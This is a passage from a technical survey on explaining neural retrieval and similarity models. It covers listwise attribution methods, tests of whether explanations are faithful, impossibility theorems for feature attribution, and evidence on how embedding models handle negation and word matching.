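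| SciFact (scientific claims) | .677 | .309 | .660 | .696 |
| NFCorpus (biomedical) | .335 | .228 | .298 | .364 |
| FiQA (finance) | .341 | .244 | .288 | .337 |

On SciFact, discarding the low-scoring tokens cut ranking quality by more than half. Garouani and Mothe conclude that these tokens, though individually weak, supply context that retrieval needs. That is plausible, because deleting a word also changes how the encoder represents the remaining ones. The cutoff was also severe, because it was the average score, which one very high-scoring token can raise above the scores of moderately useful tokens.

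Averaging may be a third cause. In the toy model, the averages over documents 1 and 2 are 4 for "flights" and 0 for "cheap", so the shortened query would be "flights". Both documents then score 4, which removes the ranking. A token that helps some top results and hurts others can have an average near zero and still determine their order, so a low average is a poor reason to delete a token. Reporting the spread of each token's contributions across the five documents would help identify such cases.

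The prompt also wrongly presents a high score as a contribution to retrieval effectiveness. Integrated gradients measures only which tokens raised the similarity of the documents the retriever returned. If those five documents are irrelevant, the highest-scoring tokens may be the ones that caused the retriever to select them, yet the prompt instructs the language model to preserve those tokens.

There is no control with shuffled scores, so the improvement over the rewrite without scores might arise because any list of numbers, whatever its values, keeps the language model from changing the query too much. Scores based on word rarity would be a harder test than shuffled ones, because in "What is actually in chicken nuggets?" the two highest-scoring words, "nuggets" and "chicken", are also the rarest.

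The gain over the original query on SciFact is modest, at 0.019. The largest reported gain on that collection, from .577 to .636 with the retriever TCT-ColBERT, looks unreliable. The original query's nDCG values are identical to its mean average precision values at all five cutoffs. At the first cutoff, nDCG should equal precision, as it does for the other three versions, but nDCG is .479 and precision is .503. One column was probably copied into the other. By mean average precision, the gain is only from .577 to .592.

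### Explaining the whole list

A rank changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Methods for whole lists therefore mask features and see how the order changes. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) calls these explanations listwise, as opposed to pointwise explanations for a single score and pairwise explanations for two documents.

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) masks the same features in every candidate, ranks the candidates again, and compares the new order with the original. It usually measures the agreement between the two orders with Kendall's tau, the share of candidate pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. It then uses Shapley values to divide this measure among the features.

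For documents 1 and 2, "cheap" alone reproduces the order and "flights" alone produces a tie, so "cheap" gets the full value of 1. Adding document 3, "budget hotels", changes the values to 1/6 for "cheap" and 5/6 for "flights", because "flights" places both flight documents above the hotel document. The listwise value averages over three comparisons, so it describes the list well but would mislead someone who only wants to know why document 1 is above document 2.

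Heuss and colleagues use a made-up system for ranking job applicants to show how explaining a ranking differs from pointwise explanation. The system multiplies an applicant's score by 0.1 if they lack the minimum requirements. When every applicant meets the requirements, that feature cannot affect the order. Its pointwise Shapley values were still high, while its RankingSHAP value was near zero.

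They also tested averaging pointwise explanations over the top five documents, which is close to what Garouani and Mothe do. The rankers used tabular data with 46 or 136 numerical features. The table shows how many places off, on average, each method ranked the three most important features.

| Method | 46 features | 136 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 21.1 | 66.9 |
| Pointwise Shapley values, averaged over the top five | 2.7 | 24.1 |
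| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The test favours RankingSHAP, because the "true" importance was the same listwise quantity that RankingSHAP estimates, only estimated from more samples. The test still shows that averaged pointwise values can be a poor substitute for listwise ones, at least for tabular features.

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) replaces Kendall's tau with nDCG and argues that RankingSHAP violates basic axioms, including completeness. The dispute is mostly about which number to divide among the features. RankSHAP's axioms are stated for a measure of ranking quality, whereas RankingSHAP divides similarity to the original order, and its Shapley values satisfy the usual axioms for that quantity. The two measures can also be close in practice, because without human relevance labels RankSHAP infers relevance from the ranker's own scores, which gives the original order a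 perfect nDCG by definition.

The explanations were tested by rebuilding each ranking from the summed contributions of the words in each document. With a BERT ranker on web passages, Kendall's tau between the rebuilt and actual order was 0.59 for ten documents and 0.39 for a hundred. RankingSHAP reached 0.45 and 0.28, respectively. A single list of word contributions appears to describe a long ranking less well than a short one.

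In one study, 30 people saw five passages and a chart of contributions and tried to guess the model's order. The rank correlation (tau) between their guesses and the model's order was 0.56 with RankSHAP and 0.52 with RankingSHAP. It was still 0.23 with random contributions, so people could recover part of the order from the passages alone.

Masking takes many model runs. With the 5,000 samples per explanation that Chowdhury and colleagues allowed, a cross-encoder ranking 100 documents would compute 500,000 scores. A dual encoder needs far less computation if only query words are masked. A ten-word query has 1,024 subsets of words, and the system can encode each subset once and compare it with the stored document embeddings. This makes it feasible to compute exact Shapley values for query words without gradients or access to the model's weights.

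### What the score leaves out

Even an exact explanation of the embedding score may not explain the ranking. Many systems split long documents into passages and, as *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes* (2021) describes, use the highest passage score as the document's score. The explanation then covers only the highest-scoring passage. If a split separates "cheap" from "flights", the document may rank low for a reason that the word contributions don't show. The same paper combines the embedding score with a keyword score, so a complete explanation of the gap between two documents' scores must include the difference in their keyword scores.

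Compressed indexes store rounded versions of the document embeddings. If two documents have cosines of 0.812 and 0.810, and rounding can shift each by 0.005, rounding alone may determine their order. Using the stored vectors in place of $d_1$ and $d_2$ accounts for this in the contributions of query words, but not in those of document words, because the encoder's Jacobian doesn't include the rounding.

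Large systems also use approximate search, which saves time by examining only part of the index but can miss a high-scoring document. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes the effect as negligible for its own collections, which it searches exhaustively and which hold at most 5,000 documents, but critical for large ones. When a document is missing from the results, an operator can compute its score directly. If that score is higher than the last result's, the document is missing because the search skipped it, not because of its wording.

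In many systems a second model, the reranker, reorders the documents that the first search found. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) gave the same candidates to three language models and found that their rankings agreed only weakly with BM25's, with Kendall's tau ranging from 0.19 to 0.41 across the models. Where a reranker sets the final order, the embedding score explains only which documents became candidates. The useful comparison is then between a document and the last candidate admitted. Explaining the order among the candidates requires explaining the reranker itself.

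## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. Completeness and plausibility are easier to check, and neither implies faithfulness.

Completeness concerns only the total of the pair contributions. Opitz and colleagues report an error of 0.001 for the total in one table, and shuffling the table's entries would not change that error.

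An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Yüksel and Kamps found that "hedge" and "gold" stood out for a financial query about gold, which looks sensible. But a list of the rarest words would often look sensible too, and anyone could make one without access to the model. A faithful explanation may also look odd, for instance if a retriever has learned to favour documents that open with a title.

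Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on the question it is meant to answer. The zero gradient for document 1, "budget airfare", correctly describes how the cosine responds to tiny changes, but not what would happen if "airfare" were removed. Each of the following tests evaluates explanations against one such question, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Models with a known answer

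The most direct test uses a model whose correct explanation is known in advance. Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits, so the matching digits account for the whole score. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a 50-dimensional embedding to reproduce the count, reaching a mean squared error of about 0.001. For each explanation method, they combined the contributions it assigned into a table of digit pairs and measured its cosine similarity with the table of true matches.

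One baseline multiplied the squared input values without using the model, and did not distinguish matching digits from other digits. Another squared the mixed second derivatives and did no better. Hessian × Product came much closer to the true matches but assigned negative contributions to some pairs that should have contributed nothing. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ removed most of these negative contributions and agreed best with the true matches.

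The test assumes that two models with the same outputs should get the same explanation. This property is called implementation invariance, and BiLRP itself lacks it when $\gamma$ is positive. The network also matches the program only on actual digits, but derivatives depend on how the network behaves between those inputs, which training does not directly constrain. The negative contributions from Hessian × Product may therefore describe an irregular network correctly. A small positive $\gamma$ gave the best agreement in this test, but users of a real encoder have no true matches to tune $\gamma$ against.

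Vasileiou and Eberle built a similar test for transformers. They trained BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences share, so only pairs of identical nouns should contribute. The average cosine similarity between the explanations and these expected pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for dot products of the token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. The dot products linked identical words of every kind, not only nouns. Hessian × Product was more selective, but it gave many pairs negative contributions.

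BERT's mean squared error on test sentences was 0.87, so a typical prediction was off by nearly one noun. The expected pairs describe the task, but the model may have solved it partly by other means. If so, even a perfectly faithful method would score below 1. The design may also favour BiLRP. The model's last layer weights each token's vector before summing, so it can ignore a word by giving it a weight near zero. BiLRP's rules for transformers treat these weights as constants, which gives ignored words contributions near zero.

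### Deleting and inserting features

For a real encoder, researchers usually remove features and measure how the score changes. A deletion test removes them in the order the explanation ranks them, most important first. If the ranking is right, the score falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test adds the features in the same order to an empty or blurred input, so a large area is better.

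In document 1, deleting "budget" lowers the cosine by 0.11 and deleting "airfare" lowers it by 0.55. The gradient is zero, so it gives no order to test. Integrated gradients with the reference token (0.5, −1) ranks "airfare" narrowly first, which agrees with the deletion test. The Shapley value with the same reference token ranks "budget" first, unlike the deletion test.

The result changes if the test replaces a word with the reference token instead of deleting it. Replacing "budget" lowers the cosine by 0.34 and replacing "airfare" lowers it by 0.11, so the Shapley value now ranks the two words correctly and integrated gradients ranks them incorrectly. A deletion test therefore also has an implicit reference input.

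Deletion can also miss words that duplicate each other. A document reading "flights airfare" has a cosine of 0.89 with the query, and the match depends on having at least one of the two words. But removing either one leaves the cosine at 0.89, because the other word's vector points in the same direction.

Moeller and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of pair methods, on CLIP models and captioned photographs. They deleted or inserted features of one input and left the other intact. Besides integrated Jacobians, they tested Interaction-CAM (the single-step version), two kinds of products between patch and token vectors, and InteractionLIME, which hides random patches and tokens, records the scores, and fits a simple model with one weight for each pair of patch and token. The table shows the areas for a CLIP model they had fine-tuned on similar photographs.

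| Method | Patches deleted (lower is better) | Patches inserted (higher is better) | Tokens deleted (lower is better) | Tokens inserted (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 65.94 | 113.35 | 4.32 | 9.26 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.43 | 86.48 | 4.05 | 9.89 |
| Interaction-CAM | 91.39 | 80.21 | 7.86 | 7.77 |
| Products of second-last-layer vectors | 88.88 | 87.53 | 7.41 | 6.72 |
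| Products of output vectors | 101.35 | 69.01 | 6.28 | 7.82 |
| Random order | 85.04 | 85.18 | 7.52 | 7.47 |

Integrated Jacobians led clearly on images, and InteractionLIME was slightly better on captions. On OpenAI's original CLIP model, the two were almost level on captions, with areas of 1.06 and 1.07 for deletion, and 1.06 and 1.04 for insertion. When patches were deleted, Interaction-CAM and both kinds of vector products did worse than a random order on both models.

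InteractionLIME's uneven results may be partly due to too few samples. A caption has about 10 tokens and an image about 200 patches, which makes about 2,000 pairs, but the method fitted their weights to only 1,000 samples. Moeller and colleagues suspect that this was enough for the tokens but too few for the patches. They also had to write their own version because the original code was unavailable, and they found it sensitive to its settings. On captions, the method may benefit from learning directly how the score responds to hidden tokens, which is close to what the test measures.

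Because these tests leave one input whole, they measure how well a method ranks single patches or tokens, but not whether it pairs the right token with the right patch. The lead of integrated Jacobians also depends on the details of the test, since the method ranked words and patches poorly in deletion tests by Baniecki and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 0.5% of the pixels at a time, up to half the image. After each step, they measured how often CLIP ranked the correct class name first among 1,000. Averaged over the deletion steps, accuracy was 0.246 with Grad-ECLIP's maps and 0.285 with those of MaskCLIP, the next best method, which compares patch features with the text. On insertion, Grad-ECLIP and a method called CLIPSurgery scored almost the same, at 0.384 and 0.383. Without its loosened attention weights, Grad-ECLIP still scored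 0.254 on deletion and 0.372 on insertion, so most of its performance comes from the gradients.

Zhao and colleagues also tested search in both directions between photographs and captions. When they deleted the pixels that Grad-ECLIP ranked as important, the correct photograph came first in 12.5% of searches on average, against 13.2% for MaskCLIP (lower is better). In searches for the caption, MaskCLIP did slightly better, at 15.2% against 15.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they deleted caption words instead of pixels, Grad-ECLIP did better than GAME, a method that combines attention maps. That lead depends partly on how many layers Grad-ECLIP combines. They used the last eight for captions because this worked well on the same validation data. Grad-ECLIP would still have beaten GAME with between two and ten layers, but would have been slightly worse with only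 the last layer.

Classification accuracy and search results depend on how several scores compare. Deleting a region that raises the scores of all class names equally would not change the accuracy, even if that region supplied most of the score that the map explains. The tests therefore come closer to checking an explanation of why one text scored higher than the others than an explanation of why the image matched the text. The published tables also lack a random order as a baseline, although Moeller and colleagues found that a method can fail to beat one.

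Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP on ordinary sentence pairs. They added the tokens of one sentence from most to least relevant and measured the distance between the partial sentence's embedding and the full sentence's. BiLRP reduced this distance fastest across their models and datasets. However, the distance involves only one sentence's embedding, and a word could move that embedding a long way without changing its similarity to the other sentence.

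### The objection that the inputs are unnatural

A photograph with half its patches missing is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may fall for that reason and not because the deleted patches supported the match. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, and Moeller and colleagues acknowledge it.

Comparing with a random deletion order helps because randomly damaged images are unnatural too. The comparison is not conclusive, since some patterns of damage are more unnatural than others. For example, deleting one connected region hides an object, while deleting scattered patches slightly damages the whole image.

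Another reply is to make edits that keep the sentence fluent. Moeller and colleagues also did this by swapping one object for another in captions. But a swap adds new evidence as well as removing the old. Replacing "budget" with "delayed" in document 1 lowers the cosine by 0.4, compared with 0.11 for deleting "budget", because "delayed" counts against the match.

The objection seems weaker for short search queries than for images. People often type fragments, so "flights" is as natural a query as "cheap flights". The objection is stronger for long passages, where deleting scattered words leaves text that nobody would write.

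### Object positions and human judgement

Image researchers also check whether a map highlights the object that the text names. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the object's outline or box. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, Grad-ECLIP scored 89%, and the next best method, CLIPSurgery, scored 58%. On the COCO photographs with OpenAI's model, integrated Jacobians scored 79%, Interaction-CAM 55% and InteractionLIME 35%.

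When an attribution map misses an object's bounding box, the method may have misrepresented the model, or the model may have relied on something outside the box, such as the snow around a snowboard. In the second case, the map is faithful but still counts as an error. Moeller and colleagues applied integrated Jacobians to several CLIP models before and after fine-tuning them on COCO, and their results show how much the model affects the outcome.

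| Model | Hits before fine-tuning | Hits after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0% | 82.9% |
| LAION | 63.3% | 83.2% |
| CommonPool | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| DataComp | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| DFN | 54.3% | 74.6% |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3% | 77.1% |

The explanation method was the same throughout, so the differences come from the models. With OpenAI's model, Interaction-CAM found the object far more often than InteractionLIME in the pointing game but did worse in the deletion test. Its order for deleting patches scored worse than random (21.04 against 20.47), while InteractionLIME's scored slightly better than random (20.25).

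Zhao and colleagues state that localisation does not measure faithfulness. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) omits the localisation test for similarity models. The paper argues that a classifier has to locate an object to name it, while two images can be similar because of a small part of each. The claim about classifiers is too strong, because they can also use the background, but the reason for omitting the test is sound. A high localisation score is still useful, though limited, evidence, because a method that produced noise would rarely hit the object.

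A more demanding test is whether explanations help people predict the model's behavior. Zhao and colleagues showed 34 people photographs with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Accuracy was 67.6% without explanations and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP's maps. However, the improvement may be due to practice, because everyone saw the questions without maps first. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.032 makes it look, because the test was one-sided. A two-sided test gives about 0.066.

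### Randomising the model

If an explanation stays the same when the model changes, it can't be explaining the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

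The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model.

With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the signs of the contributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input, so where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also finds that the rank correlation for integrated gradients drops to about zero once the last layer is random.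 For text, tokens with long vectors could have the same effect as bright pixels, so a map that shows only the size of each contribution is riskier than one with signs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, on which BiLRP relies, has a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that the method's maps for an image classifier still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. This is a good reason to run the test on BiLRP, though it doesn't prove that BiLRP fails on text, since the propagation rules and networks differ.

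The test can also mislead when a picture contains one object on a plain background. A trained and a random network may both respond mainly to the object, in which case similar maps are correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, even guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. The paper concludes that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients over guided backpropagation.

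The problem is greater for Siamese text encoders because both texts pass through the same random weights. Identical words still start out with identical vectors, and the random encoder may still match them. In the toy model, randomising the encoder by adding a random rotation after the sum leaves every score and every word-pair contribution unchanged, so the map should stay the same too. A fair test for these encoders therefore has to check how much the scores changed as well as how much the map changed. CLIP is easier to test because its two encoders have separate weights, so randomising one of them destroys the learned match.

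*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* uses layer-by-layer randomisation as one of its tests for image similarity models. Nobody seems to have published the same test for BiLRP or integrated Jacobians on a text retriever. For a retriever, the equivalent of training on shuffled labels would be training on queries paired with random passages.

### Small changes that alter the explanation

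Adebayo and colleagues cite two groups, led by Ghorbani and by Kindermans, who showed that people can manipulate saliency maps in unintended ways. Explanations of similarity can also change sharply even when nobody manipulates them, especially near a perfect match.

Suppose the vector of "budget" in document 1 is (0, 1.1) instead of (0, 1). The cosine with the query is 0.9992, and gradient × input gives "airfare" +0.017 and "budget" −0.017. If the vector is (0, 0.9), the cosine is again 0.9992, but "airfare" gets −0.015 and "budget" +0.015. Software that scales each map to its largest value would show strong attributions with opposite signs in the two cases, even though the match is practically the same.

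Both explanations are faithful to the gradient, since the document has slightly too much "budget" to match the query's direction in the first case and slightly too little in the second. An unstable explanation therefore isn't necessarily wrong, but it is useless to someone who wants to know why the document matched. Integrated gradients with the reference (0.5, −1) changes only slightly between the two cases, because most of its path lies far from the perfect match.

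A stable explanation method is not necessarily faithful. One that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable, regardless of how the model computed the score. Similarly, agreement between exact and approximate integrated Jacobians shows that the two calculations are consistent, but not that either is right.

### Evidence from retrieval and question answering

Few studies directly test whether explanations of text retrievers are faithful, and recent work mostly tests related properties. Cai and colleagues test sparse features by intervening on them, but do not test any claim about which words produced those features. Garouani and Mothe's query rewriting could work even if the contributions were inaccurate.

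*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests explanations of how a language model answers from supplied documents, the last step in many chatbots. It gives the language model two documents and checks whether an explanation highlights the one the answer came from more strongly than the other. Integrated gradients and attention weights often failed to identify that document because they usually highlighted both about equally. Two other methods did better, but no method succeeded in every case, and long documents were especially difficult.

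These results show that integrated gradients can satisfy all its axioms and still fail a basic practical test in a transformer. They don't transfer directly to embedding models, whose scores have a much simpler final step. But they matter to anyone who explains a chatbot's answer by its retrieval scores, since a document can closely match the question without contributing to the answer.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

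Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large family of methods and models, using contributions to predict how a change to the input will affect the score can be no better than guessing. Even if "airfare" contributed 0.54, more of it may not raise the score, and changing a word that contributed nothing may still affect the score.

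The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, averaged over the references if there are several. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the contribution it would get from $f_j$ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used form of the Shapley value, satisfy both conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because it is not complete.

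The theorem also requires a rich class of models. The class must include models that combine any given behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Large ReLU networks can do this, but linear models cannot, and most methods give correct answers for linear models. Finally, the reference must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image or a row of padding tokens normally does.

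Under these conditions, a user who sees only the contribution can't reliably tell any two local behaviours apart. Suppose the user has a rule for deciding between behaviours A and B. Let $p_A$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with behaviour A, and $p_B$ the same for B. Then

$$p_A + p_B \le 1,$$

which a coin flip already achieves.

A model with one feature shows that a contribution can satisfy completeness without indicating how a small change in the feature affects the output. Suppose the reference is 0 and the input is 1. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1. Both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a contribution of 1 in both cases. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first output and decreases the second. A third model could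 equal $x$ near the input but 5 at the reference. Its contribution would be −4, even though it behaves exactly like the first model near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model may depend on only one of them.

The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that contributions mislead about every trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the contribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They trained ten networks on each of five data tables and three image collections, then tested whether explanations could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, or if the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME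 (which fits a simple model around the input) sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Much of this carries over to similarity scores. With the query fixed, the score is an ordinary function of the document, and integrated gradients applied to it is complete and linear. The running example leads to a false conclusion of the kind the theorem describes. With the reference (0.5, −1), "airfare" contributes positively to document 1's cosine, yet adding a second "airfare" lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.98.

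Some of the theorem's conditions need adjusting. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the proof can't use arbitrary contributions, but the same construction works for contributions small enough to keep the score within that limit. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous inputs and expect the argument to extend to discrete inputs with many possible values. For text, the continuous version concerns small changes to token vectors, but users want to know the effect of changing words.

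The theorem covers explanations that give one number per feature, so it doesn't directly cover pair contributions. But the same counterexamples apply to integrated Jacobians when the second text has a single feature and a reference with a zero embedding. In that case, the table of pair contributions has one column, which equals the integrated-gradients contributions. BiLRP and Grad-ECLIP follow different rules, but being outside the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Moeller and colleagues cite the theorem and advise against treating their contributions as guaranteed to be faithful.

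The plain gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. But even for these questions, no method can be both stable and always right. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose output varies smoothly can give wrong advice near a point where the right advice reverses. The two near-perfect versions of document 1 lie on either side of such a point.

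### What repeated queries can establish

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it on the model. To find out whether an output is sensitive to one feature, a user can try random values of that feature and see whether the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If the feature varies over a range of size $\delta$ and the output can't change faster than $L$ times the feature, then $n$ tries detect a sensitive feature with a probability of at least

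$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five tries give 92%. With ten features that may act jointly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 tries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

Questions about words are often easier because the user has a particular edit in mind. To find out whether a document would still rank first without "budget", an operator deletes the word, encodes the new text once and compares it with the stored query embedding. This gives the exact score for that edit without gradients, a reference input or any assumption about the encoder. The result doesn't carry over to other edits. Replacing "budget" with "delayed", for example, gives a different score from deleting it.

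Deleting each word in turn from a 500-word passage takes 500 encodings, which is practical, but deleting every pair of words takes 124,750. A gradient map can help by suggesting which pairs to try first, even if it isn't fully faithful.

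## What these explanations have shown about embedding models

An explanation that may not be faithful can still suggest something about a model that a separate test then confirms. Researchers have drawn many conclusions about embedding models from pair contributions, which differ mainly in whether anyone ran such a test on them.

### Negation

Möller and colleagues took 87 sentences containing "not" from the STS benchmark and paired each with the same sentence without "not". They expected the word to contribute negatively, because it reverses the meaning. It did in only about 16% of pairs with an off-the-shelf sentence encoder and 9% with their exact model. In 90% of pairs, its contribution was less than 8% of the score for the off-the-shelf model and less than 14% for the exact one. They conclude that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation. The extra 1 in an unmodified model's total can't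 explain the positive signs, because the exact model has no extra 1 and produced even fewer negative contributions.

However, a positive contribution doesn't show that the model overlooked "not". Deleting "not" makes the two sentences in each pair identical, so their cosine becomes 1, the maximum. The word therefore lowers the score or leaves it at 1 in all 87 pairs, even though its contribution is usually positive. The contribution can be positive because it is measured relative to padding tokens, not to the sentence without the word. Subtracting the score from 1 measures the word's effect directly and requires no gradients.

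Möller and colleagues also mostly explained layer 9 of 12, where attention may already have moved the effect of "not" into the vectors of neighbouring words. They add that negative contributions are not entirely reliable, because the sum of the positive contributions sometimes exceeds the highest possible total, and the negative ones then have to offset the excess, whatever the words mean.

Retrieval tests give more direct evidence of whether a model ignores negation. In the toy encoder, if "not" has the vector (0, 0), the query "flights not delayed" has the embedding (2, −1), the same as document 2, "flights delayed". Document 2 therefore gets a cosine of 1 with the query, while document 1, "budget airfare", gets only 0.6.

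*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes NevIR, a benchmark built from pairs of contrasting queries, each with its own relevant document. A model succeeds on a pair only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. A model that ignored negation completely would rank the two documents in the same order for both queries and never succeed. A score well below 25% is therefore a sign that a model ignores negation.

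*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tests more recent retrievers. The benchmark's collection contains the original documents and versions that a language model rewrote to negate facts in them. The table shows the change in α-nDCG for the first 20 results. This measure of ranking quality rewards covering many different facts.

| Collection | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | jina-embeddings-v5-text-small |
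|---|---|---|---|
| CAsT 2020 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.01 |
| CRUX-DUC04 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| CRUX-MultiNews | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| NeuCLIR 2024 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| RAG 2024 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| RAGTIME | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

Both embedding models did worse than BM25 on all six collections, although BM25 can only treat "not" as one more word to match. This may partly be because BM25 scored lower to begin with, so its score had less room to fall. The losses were also more similar when measured by the share of facts covered in the first 20 results. On RAG 2024, this share fell by 0.23 for BM25, 0.24 for Qwen3 and 0.20 for Jina.

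*Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) tests how a negated phrase affects models that search sound recordings by text. It compares queries such as "male speech without a female voice" with the same queries cut down to "male speech", and measures how far the wanted recording ranks above one with the excluded sound. Adding the negated phrase reduced this gap in all four models, from 55.2 to 22.5 in the paper's own model and from 50.6 to 31.1 in LAION-CLAP. Naming the unwanted sound moves the query closer to it, and "without" does not fully cancel this effect. The comparison is good evidence for this explanation because nothing else in the query changes.

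*E-SENS* (2026) tries to subtract that pull. Its test set has 3,452 queries that exclude a topic, each with one document that answers the query and one about the excluded topic, in a collection of 90,406 documents. For two OpenAI and two Qwen3 embedding models, it changes the score of a document $d$ to

$$S(d) = s(d,q) - \beta\, s(d,q_{\text{trap}}),$$

where $q_{\text{trap}}$ is a separate query for the excluded topic. In the toy model, with "delayed" as the excluded topic and $\beta = 0.5$, document 1 scores 0.82 and document 2 scores 0.78, so the order is now right. At any $\beta$ below about 0.45, the delayed flight would still rank first. A larger $\beta$ also penalises good documents that happen to resemble the excluded topic, which is why *E-SENS* reports results over a range of values.

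### Which words match

Möller and colleagues ran a similar test with adjectives. They built 23 sentence pairs with opposite adjectives, such as "This house is pretty" and "This house is ugly", and 23 with synonyms. The opposites contributed less than the synonyms but rarely contributed negatively.

An encoder can produce this pattern while clearly distinguishing the two words. Suppose one coordinate represents price as a topic and another represents whether the price is low or high, so "cheap" is (1.5, 1) and "expensive" is (1.5, −1). The pair cheap–cheap then contributes 3.25, and cheap–expensive still contributes 1.25 because both words are about price. Some of the opposites in the list of adjectives are also doubtful, such as "thorough" and "erroneous".

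Their finding about place names is easier to check because it is visible in the scores themselves. They compared "A puppy was born in X" with "How many hurricanes occur in X each year?" and changed only the place. The off-the-shelf model scored the pair above 0.3 for Auckland, Cambodia and Granville, but 0.19 for Europe and 0.13 for the USA.

They computed contributions for 148,315 pairs of questions from the website Quora to see which words have this effect more generally, and averaged them for words that appeared in both questions. Place names such as Kerala and Pune ranked high, as did words for emotions, like "anger" and "boredom". Punctuation ranked lowest. The rankings from the off-the-shelf and exact models had a correlation of 0.81, but they differed on numbers. "2500" and "1500" had the highest averages in the exact model, while the highest-ranked number in the off-the-shelf model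 was only 91st.

Möller and colleagues call this lexical bias. It may help a search engine, since sharing a rare word such as "Granville" is a better sign of relevance than sharing "USA". They did not test whether rarity explains the ranking.

They also used a parser to label the grammatical role of each word in the STS test sentences, and counted which pairs of roles appeared in the top 10% of contributions. Subject–subject pairs were the most common, at about 7%, and pairs with the same role generally ranked above mixed ones. Nearly every sentence has a subject, so this result may partly reflect how common subjects are. Nikolaev and Padó provided some independent support in 2023, when they reached a similar conclusion without attributions by analysing similarity scores for artificial sentences they had constructed.

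Vasileiou and Eberle used BiLRP to study parts of speech in the same 1,379 sentence pairs. In Sentence-BERT, noun-noun pairs, noun-verb pairs, and pairs of a noun and the end-of-sentence marker contributed most. They suggest that a small set of well-chosen word pairs can predict similarity quite well. But they found a similar pattern in an untuned BERT that uses its first token's vector as the embedding. That model's correlation with human ratings was 20.3, against 84.7 for Sentence-BERT, so the types of words that match can't account for the difference in quality.

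When the sentence embedding was instead the average of BERT's token vectors, the largest contribution to the similarity score came from matching the end markers of the two sentences. Every sentence has this marker, so the match is not evidence that the sentences have similar meanings. Leaving the marker out of the average would show whether it affects the ranking of sentence pairs or only raises all scores by a similar amount.

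Their second study looked at multilingual BERT, again without training on similarity. Its correlation with human ratings was between 47.3 and 58.5 within each of the four languages tested, but between 24.8 and 35.5 for sentence pairs in two languages. The explanations suggest that this is because noun–noun and verb–verb matches contributed less in English–German sentence pairs than in English–English ones. In one German sentence pair, much of the similarity came from matching the article "eine" with itself. In other examples, the model matched "two" with "three" and "train" with "waiting".

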